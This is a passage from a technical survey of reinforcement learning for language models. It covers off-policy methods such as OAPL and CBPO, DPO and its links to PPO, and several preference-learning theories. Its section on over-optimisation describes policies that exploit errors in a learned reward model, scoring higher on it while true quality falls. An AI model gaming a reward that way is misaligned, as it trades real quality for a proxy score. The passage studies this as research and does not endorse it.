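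Taking the maximum over policies makes $C$ even larger. A large network can represent a policy that always writes one particular response. If the sampler gives each of that response's 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, $C$ is above $10^{45}$. TBRM learned from about 97,000 responses, so its success must come from something the theorem leaves out. The likely explanation is that a network's errors on similar texts are related, whereas the lemma allows arbitrary errors. Yuan and colleagues also sampled fresh responses at every step, so their experiments did not need the guarantee for arbitrary data.

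### Why generation and training drift apart

In practice, training on old data is usually a side effect of how developers schedule generation and training. Large runs use one program, called an inference engine, to generate text quickly and another, the trainer, to compute gradients. If the two take turns, one is always idle. Asynchronous systems run both continuously, so the engine often generates text with older weights than the trainer's. The number of updates by which the engine's weights trail the trainer's is called the policy lag.

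Even with identical weights, the engine that generates text and the trainer that updates the weights can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, because their low-level code carries out the same arithmetic in different ways and produces small numerical differences. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which sudden jumps in the divergence between the two contributed to the collapse of GRPO runs.

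Some developers rewrite the engine to match the trainer exactly. This slows generation and does nothing about old weights. The more common remedy adds another importance ratio to GRPO. Write $\mu$ for the engine's policy and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the trainer's policy before the current round of updates. Each token then contributes

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}\,\min\big(\rho_t\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

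The first ratio corrects for the mismatch introduced by the engine, and the clipped ratio corrects for updates since $\pi_{\text{old}}$. As the lag grows, the ratios become more extreme and the gradient becomes noisier. Developers respond by capping the ratios, deleting tokens whose ratio is too large or too small, or discarding whole responses, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does with responses to which the trainer now assigns low probability. These methods limit the noise but discard some of the generated data.

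### Two ways to make old data valid

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, study which policy gradient updates stay correct when trained on data from another policy. They consider all updates that multiply the log-probability gradient by a weight and by an advantage with a baseline for each prompt, and they require only that training stay at the optimal policy once it gets there. They prove that only two kinds of update can meet this requirement. One multiplies by the whole response's importance ratio, whose variance typically grows exponentially with response length. The other includes the KL penalty in the reward and uses the optimal soft value as its baseline.

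The station example shows what happens without either. Suppose the stored responses come from a sampler that produces "Dunno", "Turn around" and "Turn left" with probabilities 0.1, 0.89 and 0.01. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the average reward is 0.91. If a plain policy gradient keeps training on these data with that average as its baseline, each response's logit changes at a constant rate equal to its sampler probability times its advantage. The rates are −0.091 for "Dunno", 0.080 for "Turn around" and 0.011 for "Turn left". The policy ends up always answering "Turn around", because the sampler produced it 89 times as often as the better answer.

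The KL penalty fixes this because, at the optimum, the penalised reward $r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ equals $V^*$ for every response, whichever policy generated it (1.027 in the station example at $\beta=1$). Subtracting the average penalised reward therefore gives every response an advantage of zero, so no mixture of old data can push the policy away from the optimum. The update also needs no importance-sampling ratio.

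AGRO, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2025 for both fresh and old data, builds its loss from this property. It minimises the variance of the penalised reward among responses to the same prompt:

$$L_{\text{AGRO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\mu}\left(r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The variance is zero when all responses give the same constant, so AGRO doesn't need to estimate $V^*$ and avoids the bias of estimating it from a few responses. Cao and colleagues show that the gradient of this loss is, up to a factor of $2\beta$, a policy gradient with the group's mean as its baseline. They also show that the loss has the same best policies as TBRM if TBRM's network can freely adjust each prompt's value. An explicit update and a value fit are therefore the same method again, this time on old data.

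Their sample bound for it has the form

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim (H+B)\sqrt{\frac{(1+C_{\chi^2})\,\log(|\Pi|/\zeta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ counts prompts rather than responses, $B$ limits the penalty on any response, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\zeta$ is the chance of failure. $C_{\chi^2}$ sums the coverage terms over positions for the worst policy in the class, so it has the same weakness for text as TBRM's coefficient.

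### OAPL: letting the sampler lag on purpose

Ritter and colleagues accept the lag and change the objective to fit it. Their method, Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy (OAPL), penalises distance from the sampler instead of from the original reference model. It is therefore a regression version of the exponentially weighted step from $\mu$:

$$L_{\text{OAPL}}(\theta) = \sum_x\sum_{i=1}^G\left(\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\mu(y_i\mid x)} - \big(r(x,y_i) - \hat V(x)\big)\right)^2$$

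$$\hat V(x) = \frac{1}{\eta'}\log\left(\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G e^{\eta' r(x,y_i)}\right)$$

The engine generates responses into a buffer while the trainer trains on them. Every $L$ updates, the trainer copies its weights to the engine and empties the buffer. It must empty the buffer because the target contains $\mu$'s probabilities, and $\hat V$ makes sense only if one policy generated the whole group.

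If $\eta'$ equalled $\eta$, $\hat V$ would estimate the optimal value for the penalty in the loss, but Ritter and colleagues use $\eta' = 1$ and $\eta = 1000$. A problem that the sampler solves 10% of the time shows why. With $\eta=1000$, the optimal value is about 0.998, so a correct answer would have an advantage of only 0.002 and a wrong one −0.998, and training would consist almost entirely of making wrong answers less likely. With $\eta'=1$, the value is about 0.16, which eight responses estimate with little bias (0.15 on average), and correct answers have an advantage of about 0.84. Using different values is sensible, but it means the proof that the loss leads to the exact optimum doesn't cover the method they ran.

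As a correct answer becomes more likely, the log-ratio gradually reduces the push on it, which clipping does not do. For a response of 10,000 tokens, raising each token's probability by 1% gives a total log-ratio of about 100. Dividing by $\eta$ gives 0.1, which reduces the push from 0.84 to 0.74.

Ritter and colleagues tested OAPL on competition mathematics with checkable answers, starting from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model and sampling eight responses per problem. OAPL copied weights every 50 updates, while GRPO, with the extra ratio for engine mismatch, used samples at most one update old. OAPL's average scores over three runs were higher than GRPO's on AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BRUMO 2025, whether the models had one, five or ten attempts per problem. OAPL also stayed stable when they copied weights only every 100 updates.

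Entropy collapsed during training with GRPO but not with OAPL. This matters most when a user can draw many answers and keep the best. With up to 256 attempts, OAPL solved more problems than GRPO on every benchmark except BRUMO, where both were above 90% by 64 attempts. Neither method used a penalty towards the original model. Ritter and colleagues credit both the penalty towards the sampler and the infrequent copying for the higher entropy, but their experiments don't separate the two.

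The mathematics comparison favours GRPO in one respect, because GRPO's data were much fresher. It also makes both methods look better than they otherwise would, because each score is an average of the best test accuracy each run reached at any time. Ritter and colleagues also searched four settings of OAPL's two coefficients.

Their programming experiment used much older data. They used a 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model to generate eight responses to every prompt in the training set of DeepCoder, a public model trained with a modified GRPO. They dropped the prompts that had no correct response and trained for one pass, 418 updates, without updating the model that generated the responses. They then generated new responses to 4,000 prompts and trained on those for four passes. On 279 LiveCodeBench problems, the resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder at every number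 of attempts tested. Training used about 200,000 responses, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder, or 580,000 if DeepCoder's responses with a shorter length limit are counted as half.

So a regression on log-ratios can learn from a sampler that is 400 updates old. It is less certain that the threefold reduction in samples comes from the algorithm, because DeepCoder was a single earlier run by another team, with its own filters and schedule. Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce its published accuracy of 60.6%, and they report the best of their four final checkpoints. A GRPO run on the same 200,000 responses would have shown how much of the reduction comes from the loss.

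### Keeping everything

OAPL empties its buffer because its target changes with the sampler. If the target uses a fixed reference model instead, old responses stay valid.

A*-PO, which Brantley and colleagues introduced in 2025 and from which OAPL takes its loss, samples several responses per prompt from a fixed reference model before training. It uses them to estimate $V^*$, which serves as its baseline. During training it then needs only one new response per prompt from the current policy, whereas GRPO samples a group of responses every time it visits a prompt. Cheng and colleagues, whose own method is described below, report that A*-PO's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark levelled off at around eight reference responses per prompt. A*-PO trains only on new responses and discards each one after use.

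Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (CBPO), keep them. Their loss is TBRM's squared residual with a frozen estimate $\hat V$ of the prompt's optimal value in place of the learned one. For one response $y$ to a given prompt, it is

$$L_{\text{CBPO}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\left(r(y) - \hat V - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^2$$

The target for a response $y$ does not depend on how $y$ was generated. The buffer can therefore mix right and wrong worked solutions from a stronger model, samples from the reference model, and every response the policy has ever produced, without recording the probabilities with which they were sampled. Cheng and colleagues point out that the training objective as a whole does still depend on where the responses came from. The mixture in the buffer determines which errors count most.

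They tested how much history is worth keeping, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with checkable answers. The table shows averages over four benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Past rounds kept | Correct responses | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 43.07% | 65.80% |
| 4 | 43.30% | 66.64% |
| 16 | 43.60% | 66.78% |
| All | 44.56% | 68.72% |

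Keeping more responses helped at every step. A response's age also seemed to matter less than how much the model could still learn from it. Among responses more than 16 versions old, replaying those with the largest current residuals worked better than sampling evenly by age, and replaying those with the smallest worked worse.

Estimating the frozen constant used 24 of the 40 responses generated per prompt. Those 24 came from the reference model before training began, and the other 16 came from the improving policy. When Cheng and colleagues kept the training responses fixed but cut the reference samples from 24 to 8, the share of correct responses fell from 44.56% to 42.36%. TBRM learns its constant, so it doesn't need these reference samples. With the same total number of generated responses, the version of CBPO without worked solutions beat TBRM by 0.38 points with the small model and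 0.04 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The full version of CBPO took about 119 GPU hours on the small model, close to TBRM, GSPO and DAPO, while PPO took 233 because of its critic.

These margins need to be replicated independently. Each AIME 2025 score is based on 960 responses, so one response changes it by 0.10 points. Yet the reported standard deviation over five training runs is only 0.05 or 0.06 points for every method. Sampling another 960 responses from the same unchanged model should by itself make the score vary by far more than that.

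### Replay with importance ratios

Methods that retain the policy gradient's ratios tend to store far fewer old responses. Batch Adaptation Policy Optimization (BAPO), by Wan and colleagues, stores responses from only the three most recent steps and uses them to fill a batch when too few new groups contain both right and wrong answers. Its guarantee of improvement holds only if the stored responses came from a policy close to the current one.

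BAPO reuses old prompts more freely than old responses. It keeps a list of problems that the policy nearly always failed and periodically retries them with the current policy. If the policy now solves some of them, BAPO adds the new responses to the batch. This reuses the record of which problems were hard and avoids stale probabilities, but it requires generating new responses. Wan and colleagues report an average improvement of 12.5% over GRPO on mathematics, planning and visual geometry, all with checkable rewards. That figure reflects both the choice of prompts and the reuse of responses, so it doesn't measure the effect of replay alone.

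### Is value fitting "fully off-policy"?

Yuan and colleagues call TBRM "fully off-policy", which is right in one sense. With deterministic transitions, a KL penalty and the correct constant, the optimal policy makes the loss zero on any set of responses. A plain policy gradient lacks this property, as the station sampler showed.

But minimising the loss has to rule out bad policies as well as allow the best one. The station sampler produces "Turn left" once in a hundred responses, so a group of eight contains it about 8% of the time. Until it appears, the regression has no direct evidence about it, and the network's estimate could be far too high or too low. The importance ratio drops out of the gradient, as in Zhang's identity, but the samples still have to cover the relevant responses.

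Someone with only stored data can at least make the guesses cautious. Cao and colleagues study a way to do this by slightly lowering the baseline, as in asymmetric REINFORCE. Lowering it by $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to every stored response's advantage, which is the same as adding a little supervised fine-tuning on those responses, so the policy tends to stay where there are data. They prove that if $\delta$ shrinks as one over the square root of the number of prompts, the result is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, and the data no longer need to cover every policy in the class. For 10,000 prompts with eight responses each, their formula gives a $\delta$ of about 0.004. This is the reverse of the optimistic bonus, and it suits cases where nobody can collect the missing responses. The guarantee doesn't extend to good answers that the data lack, and the added fine-tuning moves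 the policy slightly away from the exact optimum.

The experiments are consistent with coverage limiting the reuse of old responses. In OAPL and CBPO, most of the old responses came from earlier versions of the same policy, which wrote similar text. Cheng and colleagues trained the small model with the same loss on three sets of data. With stored solutions and reference samples alone, 38.30% of its responses were correct. The figure was 41.84% with only the current policy's responses, and 42.69% with old and new responses plus the reference samples. Old responses helped when training also kept collecting new ones, but they were not a substitute for new ones.

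## What changes when the reward is learned from human preferences?

In RLHF, the evidence about quality is a limited set of human comparisons, and a network estimates the reward beyond them. Because these estimates can be wrong, a method that optimises the reward more completely may produce a worse model.

### From comparisons to a reward

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$. Write $y^+$ for the response a labeller preferred and $y^-$ for the other. The reward model minimises

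$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

If labellers prefer "Turn left" to "Dunno" in 88 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting reward gap is $\log(0.88/0.12)\approx2$. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 fit the station data exactly as well as 10, 11 and 12, because the loss contains only reward differences between responses to the same prompt. A response that scores 12 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another. RLOO and GRPO subtract the arbitrary offset shared by all of a prompt's rewards when they compare responses within a group, whereas PPO's critic and TBRM's prompt value have to learn it.

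The gap between two responses' rewards determines how often labellers should disagree about which is better. But many preference datasets contain only one label per pair, so they record no disagreement about any pair, and a flexible enough model can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by widening the gap. This affects the optimal policy because $\beta$ is in the same units as the reward, so doubling every gap has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

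### DPO: a policy that doubles as a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It starts from the closed-form optimum, rearranged to give the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + V^*(x)$$

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels $V^*(x)$, because both responses answer the same prompt. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives a loss that needs only the stored pairs:

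$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Write $\hat r_\theta(y)$ for $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the policy's implicit reward. The gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y^-)-\hat r_\theta(y^+)\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-)\big)\Big]$$

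The weight is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong order. In the station example with $\beta=1$, it starts at 0.5 for every pair. At the optimum, it is 0.12 when "Turn left" won against "Dunno" and 0.88 when "Dunno" won. Since "Turn left" wins 88% of the time, the opposing updates cancel on average and the policy stops changing.

DPO is closer to direct value fitting than to an explicit update. It trains the quantity that defines the policy until an equation fits the data, without needing to sample from the policy. DPO and REBEL both fit a difference between two log-ratios, but DPO uses logistic loss on preference labels, while REBEL uses squared error on measured rewards.

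### Does DPO learn a Q-function?

The derivation treats a whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, redo it token by token. Combining the policy formula with the soft Bellman equation gives, at every token,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Summing the token-level equations along a response cancels the intermediate values, as in path consistency, and gives the whole-response equation that DPO starts from. The prompt's value again cancels between two responses, so the token-level derivation leads to the same DPO loss. It also shows that each token's log-ratio is an optimal soft advantage. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that rewards and optimal $Q$-functions correspond one to one in this setting, and conclude that a language model's logits are always the optimal $Q$-function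 for some reward.

That last result also holds for an untrained model, so being a $Q$-function doesn't show that a model has learned the reward people have. Whether the corresponding reward matches theirs depends on the data.

The cancellation works only if both responses start from the same prompt and finish. If a length limit cuts a response off, the value of the unfinished text stays in the sum. The text must also be deterministic, as it must for TBRM, because an unpredictable reply from a user or search engine adds a random term to each response's sum, and these terms don't cancel. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues suggest multi-turn conversation and web browsing as applications, but their proof doesn't cover unpredictable replies.

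Even unlimited comparisons would not show where in a response the reward arose. In the station example, suppose "Turn" earns 1, "left" earns another 1 and "around" earns nothing. The totals, the preferences and the optimal policy are the same as when the whole reward comes at the end. The value after "Turn" falls from 1.523 to 0.523 and the action value of "left" falls from 2 to 1, but the advantage of "left" stays at 0.477. Comparisons can therefore determine the advantages but not the level of $Q$ in each state. Adding a constant to all the logits in a state likewise changes their level without changing the advantages.

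The evidence that DPO learns useful token-level credit is suggestive. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. In a qualitative check on selected examples, they inserted a false salary and a false job title into a correct summary, and the log-ratios changed mainly at the false words.

If the log-ratios are advantages, searching for a high-probability response is the same as searching for one with a high penalised reward. In a test of this prediction, keeping five candidate continuations at each step instead of one raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more candidates than that made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate again, which suggests that the learned reward was flawed.

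### What the comparisons leave open

Suppose labellers compare only "Turn left" and "Dunno", and prefer "Turn left" 88% of the time. At $\beta=1$, the DPO loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities at 2.96 but does not constrain the probability of "Turn around". The true optimum (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) minimises the loss, but so does (0.025, 0.900, 0.075), whose penalised reward is only 0.21, compared with 0.70 for the unchanged reference model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) says more generally that there is no theoretical guarantee on how a decrease in the DPO loss affects the expected reward.

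Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy PPO can reach by exactly optimising a fitted reward also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are ones PPO cannot reach. Their counterexample has three responses with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and one comparison between the first two. DPO can put 90% of the probability on the third response, which PPO cannot produce because of the reference penalty.

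The gap in this proof depends on a response having zero probability. A language model gives every token sequence some nonzero probability, so any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, which fits the comparisons equally well. If the reward model could be any function, PPO could reach that policy too. The practical difference must therefore come from how networks generalise and from the fact that PPO samples responses and measures the KL penalty on them.

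Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO in a small experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that the data didn't cover from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated uncovered responses, but the KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. Some of this is expected. For any policy,

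$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) \le 0$$

If developers fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred responses, those responses resemble its own samples, and their average log-probability has to fall. Even at the exact station optimum, the average log-ratio under the reference model is −0.33. The danger is that the lost probability can go to responses that were never compared. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on a single comparison between two paths through a tree. DPO and two related losses all moved substantial probability to paths outside the pair.

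### Over-optimisation

A learned reward can be wrong even about responses that the data cover. Suppose the station reward model scores "Turn around" at 3 when its true reward is 1. The exact optimum for this flawed reward changes with $\beta$ as follows:

| $\beta$ | KL from reference | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
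| 1 | 0.55 | 2.63 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 2.91 | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 2.99 | 1.01 |

The learned reward keeps rising while the true reward peaks and then falls, which is called over-optimisation. The true reward improves at first because the policy mostly stops giving "Dunno", a bad response, but it drops once the policy also stops giving "Turn left", the best response.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it at scale. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model took the labellers' place. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised those with PPO, and tracked the gold score. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, the gold score followed

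$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

which peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$, so the policy could move further before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training and didn't over-optimise more.

The reference penalty did less than its usual justification implies. Gao and colleagues found that runs with and without it had the same gold score at any given KL from the reference policy, so adding the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty limits how far a policy moves from the reference but doesn't improve its text at a given distance.

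DPO has no separate reward model to over-optimise, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with seven values of $\beta$, using DPO, SLiC (a hinge loss on the same log-ratio difference) and IPO. IPO uses a squared loss with a fixed target for the difference, so unanimous labels can't widen the gap without limit. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With weak penalties, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through one pass over the data and then got worse. IPO was the least affected of the three methods, and the smallest model was the most affected of the three sizes. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates well, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well.

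Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs predicted the win rate. Developers using DPO therefore need a separate evaluation of generated text to know when to stop training.

### Are explicit updates or value fitting more exposed?

The curves from these two experiments don't show which family is better. Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The DPO experiments used different models, data and judges. KL isn't a fair scale for comparing methods either. PPO reached the same gain in gold score at a much higher KL than best-of-$n$, but when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the learned score, the two methods looked similar and PPO reached the higher peak.

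PPO, KLQ and TBRM have the same optimum for a given reward and $\beta$, so errors in a learned reward would affect them equally if each were optimised completely. In practice, the effect depends on how close each run gets to the optimum and what $\beta$ it uses. A small $\beta$ magnifies errors in the reward just as it magnifies errors in a value network, so a reward model's mistakes would matter far more at TBRM's mathematics setting of 0.002 than at the 0.05 that Brown and colleagues used for KLQ and PPO on preference tasks. At the same small $\beta$, a clipped policy gradient with few steps is safer than an exact solution only because it stops before reaching the optimum.

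Offline value fitting methods such as DPO have an extra weakness. Nothing scores the text that the new policy writes, so the policy can drift into text that no model or person has judged. Scoring fresh samples fixes this only if the judge is reliable on them. PPO does score fresh samples, but because it optimises for high scores, it will find text that the reward model overrates.

### DPO against PPO

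Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A year later, Xu and colleagues found that a carefully tuned PPO did better than DPO. Their comparison included iterative DPO, which generates new responses, labels them with a reward model, trains on the new pairs and repeats.

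| Method | Dialogue: reward score | Safety: safe responses | Safety: helpfulness | Code: introductory | Code: competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 52.1% | −2.12 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | −2.86 | – | – |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | −2.96 | 34.2% | 3.7% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | +1.69 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

The dialogue and safety results use a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and learned rewards, and models not used in training scored the responses. The code results use a 34-billion-parameter model and checkable rewards based on test cases, and they report the share of problems solved within five attempts. When GPT-4 directly compared dialogue responses from PPO and DPO, PPO won 42% of the comparisons and lost 30%.

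On the programming problems, tuning changed PPO's results by more than the gap between tuned PPO and iterative DPO. With a batch size of 64 and without normalising advantages, PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as the model it started from. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy to 44.4%. The last change also loosens the penalty for moving away from the original model. On dialogue, all three changes together raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and even untuned PPO beat iterative DPO. Tuning therefore helped mostly on code, where the reward isn't learned from preferences.

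DPO's safety result depended on changes to its starting model and training data. Starting from the same model as PPO, it produced safe responses only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning first on safe responses from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses, and then pairs with two safe ones, raised it to 95.8%. But DPO had learned helpfulness from the pairs of safe responses, and removing them lowered its helpfulness score from 2.46 to −2.86. This filtering accounts for part of DPO's low helpfulness in the table.

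### Fresh data, a reward model or the loss?

PPO differs from DPO in three ways: it samples new responses, has a separate reward model and uses a different loss. In dialogue, moving from DPO to iterative DPO closed 0.067 of the 0.107 gap to PPO. Iterative DPO adds both new responses and a reward model, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The remaining 0.040 includes the effects of the different loss and of how often each method samples.

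Fresh data helps because it includes the current policy's mistakes. The bad station policy that answers "Turn around" 90% of the time would soon generate that response alongside "Turn left", and a judge would mark "Turn around" as the loser. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which online preference learning often did better than offline learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the fully online version of DPO, which samples several responses from the current policy, scores them with a reward model, pairs the highest with the lowest, and applies the DPO loss. This uses fresh data and a reward model without needing a critic, but it discards the size of the score difference, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 3.

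Online labelling also takes more work, because a person or reward model has to judge responses throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses a compromise that takes less work. The starting model generates a batch of responses before DPO training, and developers can mix them with existing pairs. These responses match the policy at first, but less closely as it changes.

An experiment has to hold the responses fixed to isolate the effect of the reward model. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) includes such a condition. It trains a preference model on the stored pairs, then fits DPO's implicit reward to that model's outputs by squared error. The policy and the preference model are both 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models, so a larger network can't explain any difference. The preference model's graded targets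 may help because training no longer pushes the implicit reward gap to grow without limit when a pair has only one label.

*DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) also changes the loss. It scores each pair with a reward model, applies the exponentially weighted update to the policy's probabilities for the two candidates, and trains the policy to match the result. With a 410-million-parameter model and three random seeds, the policy ranked held-out pairs correctly 56.0% of the time, compared with 52.4% for DPO. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and ranking accuracy is the measure that failed to predict the quality of DPO's summaries. Zhang and colleagues say that PPO with the same reward model would be a fairer comparison, because DPO had no reward model.

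The evidence is strongest that training on fresh responses scored by a judge helps, and weakest that the choice of loss matters. In Xu and colleagues' programming tests, iterative DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning even though the labels were nearly perfect, which counts against DPO's loss on hard tasks. But when none of the five sampled programs was correct, they used a stored human solution as the winner, so for the hardest problems only the losing program in each pair was on-policy.

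### When is it easier to learn a reward than a policy?

A simple reward can have a complicated optimal policy. A reward model only has to score a complete response, while the optimal probability of each token depends on the rewards of every possible continuation. For example, it is easy to check that a poem's last line rhymes, but the right probability for an early word depends on how many good rhymes it leaves available.

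Nika and colleagues compare the two routes for linear rewards and for policies whose logits are linear in fixed features. With $n$ comparisons, $d_R$ reward parameters and $d_P$ policy parameters, the shortfalls in true reward are of order

$$\text{reward learning: } \beta K + \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \beta K + \frac{d_P}{\beta n},$$

where $K$ is the KL from the reference model to the policy with the highest reward, and the formulas leave out constants, logarithms and how well the data cover the features. Reward learning can use a very small $\beta$ in this analysis, but DPO can't because its second term would grow. DPO's best choice is $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives a shortfall of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. If the policy has 100 times as many parameters as the reward, DPO then needs about 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

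The result reverses if the reward model has the wrong form. If the best linear reward still has an error of $\epsilon$, the bound for reward learning gains a term of $2\epsilon$ that more data can't remove. DPO can shrink the corresponding term by lowering $\beta$ as the amount of data grows, provided its policy class contains the optimal policy. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Shi and colleagues, which similarly concludes that reward learning, DPO or online DPO can each perform best, depending on whether the reward or the policy is easier to represent.

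These bounds assume exact optimisation and fixed data. DPO's bound also applies only when there are enough comparisons, so it is an unreliable guide to large language models, which usually have far more parameters than comparisons. In practice, the reward model and the policy are often networks of similar size, and their parameter counts don't measure the relevant quantity, the complexity of the function each has to learn.

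### Preferences that no reward can represent

A group's preferences can form a cycle, which no reward can reproduce. Suppose three people rank a short answer, a detailed one and a friendly one. The first ranks them short, detailed, friendly. The second ranks them detailed, friendly, short, and the third friendly, short, detailed. Two of the three people prefer short to detailed, two prefer detailed to friendly, and two prefer friendly to short. To match all three majorities, the short answer would need a higher reward than itself. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, when the actual split is 67% to 33%. A larger Bradley–Terry reward model can't fix this, and neither can DPO, which relies on the same model of preferences.

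A different goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which Rafailov and colleagues mention under its name from the theory of bandits, the von Neumann winner. In the example it gives each style one third of the probability. Finding it is a game in which the policy plays against itself, and the exponentially weighted update suits such games well. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) uses the win rate against the current policy as the reward:

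$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_k(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\,\succ\,\pi_k)}$$

SPPO fits $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_k)$ to $\eta\left(P(y\succ\pi_k)-\tfrac12\right)$ by squared error, where $P(y\succ\pi_k)$ is the probability that people prefer $y$ to a response from $\pi_k$. It subtracts one half because that is the average win rate under $\pi_k$. SPPO uses regression to make an explicit policy update.

The reward now changes whenever the policy does, which the regret bound for exponential weights allows. The advantage of a rival policy $\pi'$ in round $k$ is $P(\pi'\succ\pi_k)-\tfrac12$. Averaging the bound over $K$ rounds, with the best step size, gives

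$$P(\pi'\succ\bar\pi) \le \frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_1)}{2K}},$$

where $\bar\pi$ picks one of the $K$ policies at random for each response. If the starting model writes some response once in a million attempts, that response beats $\bar\pi$ at most 60% of the time after 690 exact rounds.

The guarantee covers the average policy and not the latest one. In the three-style example, the even mixture $\pi'$ ties with everything, so its advantage is always zero. The identity behind the bound then reduces to

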